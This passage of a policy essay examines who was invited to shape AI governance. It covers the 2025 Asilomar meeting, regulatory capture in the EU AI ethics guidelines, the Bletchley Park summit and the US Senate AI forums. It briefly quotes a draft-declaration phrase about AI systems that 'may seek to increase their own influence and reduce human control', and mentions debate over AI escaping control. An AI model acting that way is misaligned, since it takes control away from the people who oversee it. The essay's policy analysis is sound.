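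The claim about industry control is weaker. Blue and Hogan say that the wealthy people and technology institutions behind the conference all had financial interests in AI. But their own list of FLI's founders includes two university physicists as well as a technology entrepreneur and a researcher from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They also cite Google's dismissal of two AI ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. That may show how little principles count inside a company, but it isn't evidence of who controlled the conference. Industry control also doesn't easily explain FLI's 2023 call for a pause in AI development. Blue and Hogan themselves say a pause conflicts with the industry's search for profit, and an organisation working to entrench the companies would be unlikely to ask for one. However, FLI's podcast host disclosed that Musk supports the institute, so it does have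 links to industry money.

### Who frames the public's questions

FLI can answer part of the democratic objection. It published the conference schedule and all the talks, and it gave two of its critics a friendly hour on its podcast. The host, Ariel Conn, said she was unconvinced that telling the public about risks would stop research. This is much more open than the Chatham House Rule allows. But FLI did all this after it had picked the guests and the topics, so it answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge that the public could only react.

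A harder problem for the critics is that public involvement also needs an organiser, who has to decide which citizens to ask, what to tell them and how to word the question. Jasanoff and colleagues accept this in Issues in Science and Technology, where they describe focus groups and citizens' juries as one-off consultations on terms that somebody set in advance, and say that these fail to reach poor and marginal people in any meaningful way. Even the Cambridge board said that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside its remit, because the council had asked it only about hazards to residents.

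As a remedy, they favour a model from a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, in which experts and the public return to the original framing of the question as experience accumulates and change it if it has left something out. This would reduce the influence of whoever framed the question first. It would also be slow, and a government that wants rules for a fast-moving technology may not be willing to wait.

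The organisers of a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in 2025 tried to take the criticism into account. The historian Luis Campos, its lead architect, acknowledged in his welcome address that some people remember the 1975 meeting as elitist, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About 300 people attended, including artists, social scientists and people from Indigenous organisations. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the results. The participants produced 27 separate texts, called entreaties, each of which needed only 10% support to pass. In 1975 the scientists had committed themselves to precautions that the NIH could turn into rules. The entreaties ask other people to act, so they contain no such commitment for a regulator to use. Members of the public still attended mostly as an audience.

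Including a broader group of people seems to have made agreement harder at the 2025 conference than at the 1975 one, though the comparison isn't a clean one. The 2025 conference also had five broad themes to agree on, while the 1975 one had a single problem, and the field had grown much larger by then. Imperiale, a scientist, told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should no longer decide alone, but also that cheap and widespread tools made another Asilomar hard to imagine.

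### Austin's restatement in 2026

In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) applied the democratic objection to the White House accord about two weeks after the companies signed it. Kennedy had complained about scientists, but Austin objects to company executives and government officials making decisions in "backroom meetings" and answering to nobody for them. Austin also takes extinction risk seriously, and cites it alongside cyberattacks and harm to children as a reason the public should have a say. A person can therefore accept the democratic objection without sharing Blue and Hogan's view of which risks matter.

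Unlike Kennedy, Austin has polling on what Americans want. In one poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Polls are a poor guide to the details of a law, but the last question did mention a drawback. If the figures are roughly right, a more representative group would probably have asked the companies for more than a voluntary promise.

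One reply is that the president who hosted the meeting was elected, unlike Berg. Austin answers that the accord involved no legislative choice, open process or public vote, and that officials had substituted their own preferences for the public's. That criticism is fair, but inviting more people to the White House might not have produced the standards that people told pollsters they wanted. Congress, which is elected and does much of its work in public, had not passed them either.

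Austin wants any system of AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable, and doubts that the companies' own plans would achieve this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release safety testing and incident reporting. They say it is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin points out that the brokers' body works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The AI companies' body has no such overseer, and Austin thinks it unlikely to get one while Congress is deadlocked.

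## The case that they favour the companies being governed

The charge of regulatory capture is about the guests' commercial interests, so opening a meeting to the public doesn't answer it. A televised hearing can also favour companies, if only companies testify or if everyone else in the room depends on them for the facts. Austin's democratic objection is different, because it is about the public's exclusion. Austin could still have made it if the White House had invited philosophers instead of chief executives in September 2026, but a charge of regulatory capture would have been odd, since philosophers don't sell AI. Berg's warning about company scientists was an early version of the capture charge, and some senators made the charge about Schumer's forums.

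Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and does so because industry influenced the policymakers. This definition excludes good rules that a company persuaded a minister to adopt and bad rules that officials came up with on their own.

### Weaker rules or heavier ones

Rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions mostly worry that large companies will use their access to weaken the rules, for instance by persuading a government to accept promises instead of passing a law. They have in mind results like the White House accord.

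Start-ups, their investors and developers of open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) tend to have the opposite worry, that the same large companies talk up the dangers of AI to get rules that only a large company can afford. The economist George Stigler described this kind of regulatory capture in 1971. Suppose a law requires a $2 million safety test for every new model. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $5 million.

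These two theories make different predictions about laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the rights groups are correct, large companies will try to raise that threshold so that the law covers fewer of their models. If the start-ups are correct, large companies will try to lower it, and will oppose exemptions for open-source models, so that smaller rivals have to comply as well.

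The lobbying over the EU's AI Act fits the first prediction better. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to raise the threshold and widen the open-source exemption. These efforts were not limited to the largest companies. Two other experts mentioned Mistral, a French start-up, and Cédric O, a former French official who lobbied for a provision that would exempt it. Start-ups complain about rules that favour big companies, but they also have their own reasons to want weak rules.

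Both complaints would be true of some rules. A former congressional staffer suggested to Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. Such a law would cost them almost nothing and still force competitors to catch up. Moving duties from the companies that develop a model to the businesses that use it would have a similar effect.

The bigger conflict is over remedies, since rights groups want binding rules and many start-ups want fewer rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the start-ups some support, warning that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, adds that the danger comes from lawyers, doctors and teachers as well as AI companies, because these professionals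 also have incomes to protect and might steer a regulator against AI that would benefit everyone else.

But the rights groups think having no rules is exactly what the companies want. The LessWrong post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that complain of capture to avoid regulation, and Wei and colleagues also doubt that all such complaints are sincere. An insincere complaint can still be correct, but its insincerity is a reason to ask what the company would prefer instead.

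### How it could happen without bad faith

All of this can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe. Officials often know they don't understand the technology, so they ask people who do, and many of those people work for the companies. The former staffer recalled a congressional hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited its business. An official who has no other source will find it hard to separate the two. The staffer also thought companies preferred to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating a military strategy using the military's own statistics.

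Guests can also share a company's assumptions without taking orders from it. According to the same staffer, companies often support academics who already agree with them, rather than paying anyone to change their mind. This selection tilts the discussion even if everyone involved is sincere. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking at a conference with a small group of people who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large percentage said they had.

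Companies can also influence the result through early drafts. A policy executive at a European think tank thought the stage before a legislative proposal exists might be the most important, because it determines what the law will look like. Companies can provide a first draft even without attending a meeting. Another expert said company safety policies and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation.

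However, employees don't always want what their employer wants. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats AI researchers as a group with its own views, and recounts that 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven for the US Department of Defense. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. This is a good reason not to assume that people share their employer's views, although governments are more likely to invite a chief executive than someone who signed the letter.

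### What the interviews and press reports show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so they spoke to slightly more than 17 people. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

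In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control over information in 9. Most interviewees nevertheless did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

The figure of 15 shows less about closed meetings than it might seem to. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels and asked which mattered, so not all of them raised agenda-setting unprompted. The term was also broad, and included talk of an arms race with China and the choice of safety metrics. One expert did describe companies hosting workshops where they framed the risks for policymakers, which is much closer to a closed meeting. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not random, that they looked only at US policy, and that they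 left out ways industry influence might do good.

The interviews are more useful on the dispute between rights groups and start-ups. Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. One of the three said companies weren't yet trying to do this because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that would no longer hold once the products made money. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. This argument is convincing for companies that want to build the largest models, but less so for a small company that adapts someone else's.

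*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses press coverage instead. It defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. Among the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which again fits the fear that companies will get weak rules better than the fear that they will get heavy ones.

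But a company that makes this argument at a summit has only tried to persuade someone, and it may be right. Showing capture in Wei and colleagues' sense would require evidence that a government gave way and that the public was worse off. A count of press reports can't establish either, though it can help identify which arguments to look for when a text changes.

### The red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines

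Several participants later described how one text changed. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policy. The group was considerably more open than a typical closed meeting. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), the Commission chose the 52 members from nearly 500 applicants after an open call and promised to publish agendas and minutes. The group published a draft in December 2018, and more than 500 people commented on it. Even so, the Commission picked the members, who decided the final wording.

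Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz who represented European universities in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, added the industry associations and counted 26, exactly half the group. The digital rights organisation Access Now, which had a member in the group, complained in *Laying down the law on AI* of "a majority of business representatives", a slight exaggeration. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, had worked for Nokia and sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP.

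The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After holding workshops, they listed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic facial identification, and AI systems that people cannot recognise as AI. A mailing-list message, *Articolo What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, reproduces Metzinger's newspaper account of what happened next. Ala-Pietilä asked "in a gentle voice" whether they could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the words "red lines" as well. Metzinger says the group deleted three of the red lines and weakened the rest, which became "critical concerns".

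Metzinger called this ethics-washing, meaning that companies encourage ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. Haggstrom, who had helped Metzinger with some of the unsuccessful drafting, agreed in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

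Others involved gave a different account. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, stresses in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the group had to adopt the text by consensus, so companies could not simply outvote other members. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent, but all of them, including Metzinger, signed. Smuha adds that members often did not divide by sector on the most controversial points. Orgalim, an industry member, welcomed the principles as "consensual" in *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach* (2019). In BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), three consumer and rights organisations with members in the group also supported the guidelines, but only as a beginning.

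Consensus is a weaker protection than Smuha suggests, because any determined group can block a sentence that other members want to keep. Smuha's point about sectors is better, and the section on long-term risks supports it. Metzinger wanted the guidelines to discuss AI that might become conscious or escape control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if those concerns stayed, and the section shrank to a footnote. If Metzinger had described only the result, a reader might easily have blamed the companies.

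Academic members can also have links to industry. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Floridi and another member, Andrea Renda, were asked about outside funding and denied that it had affected their work in the group. Metzinger, who represented universities, wanted the EU to fund a professorship in the applied ethics of AI at every one of them. That may well be a good idea, but it shows that universities also had something to gain.

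Metzinger's complaint that nothing in the guidelines was non-negotiable also needs qualifying. The final text, as Smuha quotes it, describes certain fundamental rights as "absolute" and adds that where no trade-off is ethically acceptable, nobody should go ahead with the system in that form. The group kept the idea of a limit but dropped the firm list of prohibited uses. Losing the list still matters, because a developer can agree that human dignity is absolute and still believe that a particular scoring system respects it.

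### What became of the red lines

In June 2019 the same 52 people published their policy recommendations. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from ALLAI, which Dignum co-founded, lists a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals first among the most eye-catching recommendations. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* criticised the recommendations for trying above all to spread AI quickly, but applauded the proposed ban and the call for tighter limits on biometric identification. Klöver and Fanta had reported that Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting them. Joint drafting by a consumer advocate and a lobbyist may have helped, though the document's different purpose may explain more.

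The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, did ban some uses of AI. It prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies may not use AI to manipulate people in seriously harmful ways, build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, or, in most cases, read employees' emotions at work. The Act mainly requires disclosure for AI that people might not recognise as AI. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons.

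So if the companies wanted to keep red lines off the European agenda, they did not succeed permanently. The group may not deserve much credit for the bans either, since the Commission, the member states and the European Parliament also shaped the law. In 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

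The charge of delay is harder to dismiss. The Act's prohibitions began to apply in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines came out. Klöver and Fanta report that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, which suited Digitaleurope. But that pause lasted only months, and ordinary European lawmaking took up most of the remaining time.

A more lasting omission may be a subject that was never included, so nobody had to delete it. Access Now complained that the guidelines did not deal with the advertising business model behind many of the big technology companies' scandals. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found that the recommendations barely acknowledged who controls the infrastructure of the digital economy. These gaps suited the largest companies very well, but they are nondecisions of the kind Debnam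 found hard to interpret, because the group might have left the subjects out without pressure from anyone.

### Telling capture from advice

If Metzinger and Pachl are even roughly right, companies had some influence on the wording of the guidelines. Whether this was capture depends partly on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation. Someone who cares most about innovation could think the group was right to take the advice to delete the red lines.

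It helps to ask whether an independent person could check the reason for a change. If an engineer says that a proposed test doesn't detect dangerous behaviour, another engineer can run the test. An executive's claim that strict rules will drive research abroad can't be checked this way. Metzinger, in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), called this a good argument, but also recalled companies openly threatening to leave Europe if it regulated them. A company that makes this prediction can also make it come true, so officials should treat it partly as a bargaining position.

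Advice is also more credible when it goes against the adviser's interests. A company that asks for a test its own model would fail is probably not trying to capture the regulator. If it asks for a test it already runs, the advice may still be good, but officials would want to hear it from someone who doesn't benefit. They would also want to compare the company's private and public statements, since Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation more warmly in public.

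The best evidence of capture would be a series of drafts showing who asked for each change and why. If the text kept moving towards what the companies wanted while independent experts kept objecting, capture would be a much better explanation than advice. For the red lines, the public mainly has the recollections of members who lost the argument. Under the Chatham House Rule it would have had even less, because Metzinger could have reported that the phrase was removed but not that the chair and the industry representatives had asked for its removal.

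## Who was invited to Bletchley Park and the US Senate forums

The complaints about exclusion and company influence both depend partly on whether the choice of guests determines which risks are discussed at a meeting, or whether the host has already determined this by choosing the subject.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 is a good case to examine because the British government published the programme, guest list and discussion summaries, and reporters saw a draft of the declaration. The US Senate's AI Insight Forums, held that autumn, are a useful comparison because they covered a much wider range of subjects.

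### Frontier AI and the hundred places

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 and appointed Matt Clifford, who invests in start-ups, as one of two representatives to prepare it. A week after the summit, Clifford explained to MPs why it had focused on frontier AI, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and not even the developers could predict what those models would be able to do. This is a good reason to meet quickly about new models, but it doesn't show that the harms of older systems were less urgent, and Clifford didn't claim that it did.

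The government had narrowed the summit to frontier AI before Clifford announced who could come. Tech Monitor quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who was by then already worried about the narrower scope. Clifford wanted about 100 people, split roughly evenly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He kept the number low because Bletchley Park is small and he wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). The only companies invited would be those building the most powerful models.

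Clifford denied that this would let large companies "pull up the drawbridge". He argued that scrutiny should fall on companies with potentially dangerous systems, and that those with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. The plan's critics had different objections. Ryan Carrier, who runs the AI standards group ForHumanity, told Tech Monitor that the summit might become a closed and undemocratic meeting with industry. Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist, thought it needed more companies, specifically start-ups.

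On 16 October the UK government published the programme, which listed eight roundtables for the first day. Four covered risks from the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in its abilities, loss of human control over it, and its integration into society (including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality). The other four were about what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

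The UK government did not publish the list of attendees for the Bletchley Park summit until 31 October, the day before it began, which left little time for anyone to act on an omission. Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* reported that The Citizens, a non-profit that works on data rights, had asked for the list several times, and that officials had replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far ahead.

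### The official list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 120 organisations as confirmed attendees: 46 under academia and civil society, 40 from industry, 27 governments besides the host, and seven multilateral organisations such as the United Nations. About 150 people attended, 50% more than Clifford had planned.

Academia and civil society is the largest group, but universities, research institutes and think tanks supplied 30 of its 46 entries.

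| Kind of organisation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and parts of universities | 17 | Stanford, Birmingham, Oxford Internet Institute |
| Research institutes and think tanks | 13 | Alan Turing Institute, Brookings, RAND |
| Groups that campaign or press for policy | 7 | Algorithmic Justice League, Mozilla Foundation, Future of Life Institute |
| State and intergovernmental bodies | 4 | Chinese Academy of Sciences, African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights |
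| National academies | 2 | Royal Society, British Academy |
| Others | 3 | Open Philanthropy (a funder), Partnership on AI, Cohere for AI |
| Trade unions | 0 | |

The boundaries are debatable, since the Ada Lovelace Institute and New York's AI Now Institute are listed in the table as campaigners but do research as well as pressing for policy. Still, it is hard to count more than ten campaigning groups under any sensible definition. Two of the seven, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, are best known for work on catastrophic risks, so perhaps five came mainly to talk about harm from existing systems and the companies behind them.

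Some of the other entries are odd. Cohere for AI was the research arm of Cohere, a company also listed under industry. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that Clifford chaired. Conversely, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, is mistakenly listed among the 40 industry entries.

Half of those 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN counted 34 technology companies and six other bodies, including the trade association techUK. Of the companies, 18 were large established firms and 16 were start-ups or growing companies. Almasque's complaint about start-ups was therefore partly mistaken.

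The organisers did not keep to Clifford's rule about the most powerful models either. They invited Darktrace, which sells cybersecurity, and Helsing, which makes defence technology, though neither was building a rival to GPT-4. There may have been good reasons to invite them, but after such exceptions, a shortage of places doesn't explain why the organisers couldn't find one for a trade union. The narrow scope explains it better, because unions know how employers use scheduling and hiring software, and hardly any of that software was frontier AI.

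Clifford has since taken up a senior role at Anthropic, one of the companies on the list. Onwurah, who chairs the same committee of MPs, wrote to the government to ask how it had assessed the conflict of interest before letting Clifford stay on at ARIA. His later job isn't evidence that he favoured anyone in 2023, but it shows why a host should publish the criteria for invitations along with the names, so that outsiders can check the choices without guessing at motives.

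### The smaller group on the second day

On the second day the summit split into two meetings. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met ministers from all the countries, including China, and they agreed to commission a report on the state of the science. Sunak met a smaller group, with what Clifford called "a separate invite list". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) listed the United States, the EU, Italy, France, Germany, Australia and the UN among those due at the first session, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video.

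Nine AI developers then joined. Seven had already made voluntary commitments at the White House, and the organisers added Elon Musk's company and Mistral, the latter because it favoured open-source models. All nine agreed to work with governments to test their next models for extreme risks before release. The agreement wasn't binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory a company could withdraw from it "tomorrow".

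China was not at that meeting. Clifford said there had been no quarrel about it. Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers, Western ones did not serve Chinese customers, and the two sides lacked the trust on security that the testing required. The guest list here therefore affected which agreement was possible more than which risks people discussed.

Amba Kak, the head of AI Now, spoke to the ministers and executives on the second day, although Byline Times had expected no one from civil society to be there. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023) is about the concentration of data, computing power, talent and money in a few companies, several of which had people in the room. Kak also called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices". One critic was enough to raise the subject, but getting anyone to act on it would probably have taken more. The main agreement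 of the day was between governments and the companies Kak was worried about.

### The open letter and the attendees' statement

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose member unions represent 5.5 million British workers. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

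The signatories complained that the government had invited few civil society groups and that the summit was "overly focused" on remote risks from systems built by companies that now wanted to shape the rules. They wanted the summit to deal with algorithms that fire people, loan decisions based on someone's postcode, police use of AI, and large companies squeezing out small businesses and artists. They asked for the communities most exposed to such harms to take part as equals at the summit and in the work that followed.

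The two complaints are related, but a government could have fixed one without the other, for instance by putting workplace software on the programme and inviting only employers and software companies to discuss it. AI Now and Mozilla signed the letter and had representatives at the summit, so some signatories were objecting to the summit's scope and to the exclusion of other groups.

On the first day of the summit, some of the guests published a statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington. The statement has 12 signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, although Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that 11 organisations had signed.

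This group proposed more detailed remedies. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws before anything else. They also asked for new laws requiring independent tests at every stage of a system's development and use, a way for injured people to get redress, and powers for regulators to punish offenders. They said researchers who advise governments should be independent of the industry and should test systems where people use them as well as in laboratories. The signatories described their views as those of "a limited few", because the government had invited only a small share of the civil society groups that work on AI.

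These guests still thought the discussion was too narrow. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who signed the statement, told Scientific American that the main conversations left out the workers who label data for AI companies. Her invitation let her notice the omission but evidently didn't give her enough influence to correct it.

### How Clifford and Martin replied

MPs put the complaints to Clifford and to Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology. Mian thought reporters had "massively oversold" the split between groups worried about present harms and companies worried about extinction. Clifford rejected the distinction between long-term and short-term risks because, he said, the next generation of models was months away. He also counted bias as a safety risk. Officials had opened one roundtable with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice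 to a user who seemed to be working class.

The demonstration shows that the summit did not ignore bias, but it is a weaker answer to the letter because it concerned bias in a frontier model. People who had lost jobs because of much simpler programs would still have been outside the summit's scope. Clifford partly conceded this when he told the same MPs that the summit had focused on catastrophic risk in particular, and that how far bias and unequal economic effects count as safety was still an open question.

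Mian also pointed to the government's pre-summit discussions with the Royal Society, the British Academy and techUK. All three were then invited to the summit, so these discussions did little for groups that were not. Not everyone who took part thought the balance was right. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK's AI Safety Summit*, issued after the summit, the four national academies, two of which had been invited, welcomed the progress but said that governments must also address near-term risks.

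Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley Park and defended the event more bluntly. "The alternative was not a better event", he said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), but no event at all. In a longer essay, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin admitted that the right people were not all there and that the discussion needed to be far bigger, but said that nobody else had offered to host.

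The government could have given a few of the 40 industry places to unions and kept everything else the same. It is hard to believe that OpenAI or the US government would have stayed away because of the TUC. Martin is probably right that there would have been no summit in November 2023 without Sunak, but that doesn't mean Sunak had to choose between this guest list and no summit.

Martin's account of the arguments inside is more useful to the defence. He describes a polite but basic disagreement between people who feared extinction, optimists such as Meta's Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, and a middle group, including himself, who saw separate, manageable problems. He thought hype about remote threats had once diverted governments from ordinary cybersecurity, and worried that the same would happen with AI. The guests did not all share the government's emphasis, and some of those most sceptical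 of it worked for a large AI company.

### Who negotiated the declaration

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on the first day of the summit, before most of the guests could have influenced it. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported for Bloomberg on a draft dated 16 October, the day the programme came out. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, five days before the open letter and six days before the public learned who was coming.

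Governments negotiated with each other. Clifford worked on the summit for ten weeks, spoke to the White House weekly and then daily, spent a lot of time with the European Commission, and went to Beijing. Milligan and Deutsch say that the draft went to "attendees", so companies or researchers may also have seen it, but only countries and the EU were going to sign. Clifford wouldn't tell MPs what had happened in the negotiations. He told them only that the hardest questions at the summit included open-source models, how broad "safety" should be, and the place of poorer countries.

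The differences between the draft and the final declaration give some idea of what the governments wanted changed. In a sentence about potentially catastrophic harm, the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models became the "most significant" ones. Developers of "potentially dangerous" systems became developers of "potentially harmful" ones. The biggest change was to a passage about AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is much less alarming and also harder to understand.

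All of these edits made the text milder. If AI companies were using the summit to talk up remote dangers, as some critics suspected, they did not get their way on these sentences. The text more likely became milder because 28 countries had to agree on it. China's invitation probably affected the declaration more than any other. Matt Clifford told ChinaTalk that he had always expected the global part of the summit to be "thin", and that Britain thought a conversation about governing AI wouldn't be credible without China.

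The list of countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration differed slightly from the list of confirmed attendees. Chile signed without being a confirmed attendee, and New Zealand, which was on the attendee list, did not join the declaration until October 2024.

The declaration also covers much of what the letter asked for. It mentions AI in housing, employment and justice, and lists human rights, fairness, privacy and the mitigation of bias among "critically important" issues. Milligan and Deutsch, who quoted only parts of the draft, don't mention such a passage, but it could have been there from the start. Either way, governments put these risks into the text without a union or a large human rights group present.

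But the signatories did not promise to do much about these issues. They welcomed the work other international bodies were doing on them, and set their own agenda, which was to identify the risks of frontier AI, build policies to deal with those risks, and support research. The open letter was concerned with which risks were on the agenda rather than which ones the text mentioned, and the agenda kept the scope that the government had chosen in the summer.

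### What the guests could still affect

The declaration was already finished, but guests could still influence the conclusions of the roundtables, which the government published as summaries agreed with each chair. The best evidence that attendance mattered comes from the roundtable on AI in society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the attendees' critical statement. The programme had promised a discussion of elections, bias, crime and inequality. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the participants concluded that known frontier systems were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This wording applied "existential", a favourite word of people who worry about extinction, to present harms. The participants also wanted governments to clarify how existing laws on privacy and liability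 apply to AI, and to put ordinary citizens on advisory boards.

A different chair might well have produced a milder summary, and Schaake was chair only because she had been invited. Other tables also went beyond the government's position. Participants at the table on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Those at the scientists' table warned about concentrated power and asked to hear from the public.

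None of the eight summaries mentions workers, jobs or trade unions. Dismissal by algorithm was the first example in the open letter, but the people most likely to have raised it were not there. Critics of guest lists predict this kind of gap. However, work wasn't in the programme either, so the summaries could have had the same gap even if a union official had attended every session.

The summaries also had the least authority of the summit's documents. The government published them as chair and said that they were not its policy. Guests who represented neither a government nor a frontier AI developer could shape the summaries, but governments had already written the declaration, and a smaller group dealt with testing.

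### The Senate forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. With the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, he held nine private AI Insight Forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), published by the non-profit publication Tech Policy Press, records the guests and what they said afterwards.

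The first forum had 22 guests. Around 60% were well-known figures from technology companies, including Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, and the rest included civil society and union leaders, among them Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO. More than 65 senators attended. The organisers meant the forum as a dialogue between experts, and Schumer and his three colleagues asked the questions. Under rules that Axios reported beforehand, the other senators, some 60 of them, could not question the guests or make remarks, even though they were hearing about the technology from the chief executives of companies they might regulate.

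Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who was there, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws and asked why even the press couldn't come in. DailyAI's *The first AI Insight Forum* quotes the Republican Josh Hawley, who didn't see why the Senate would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" and then shut out the public. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, disabled and queer people included. More than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer because nobody like them had been invited.

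Schumer replied that the group was balanced and diverse, with people from labour, civil rights, universities and defence as well as technology. This overstated the first forum's balance but was more accurate for later ones. Miller counted 108 guests over the first six forums, of whom 44 were from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. If about 13 of the 22 guests at the first forum were from industry, industry's share over the next five was roughly 31 out of 86, or 36%.

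By this measure the Senate did slightly better than Bletchley Park. Industry supplied 40 of the 86 organisations at Bletchley (47%), excluding governments and multilateral bodies, and 41% of the guests at the first six forums. The difference is small, and the Bletchley figure is a share of organisations while the Senate figure is a share of people. Miller's civil society category also includes think tanks of the left and right, so it is inflated in some of the same ways as the British list.

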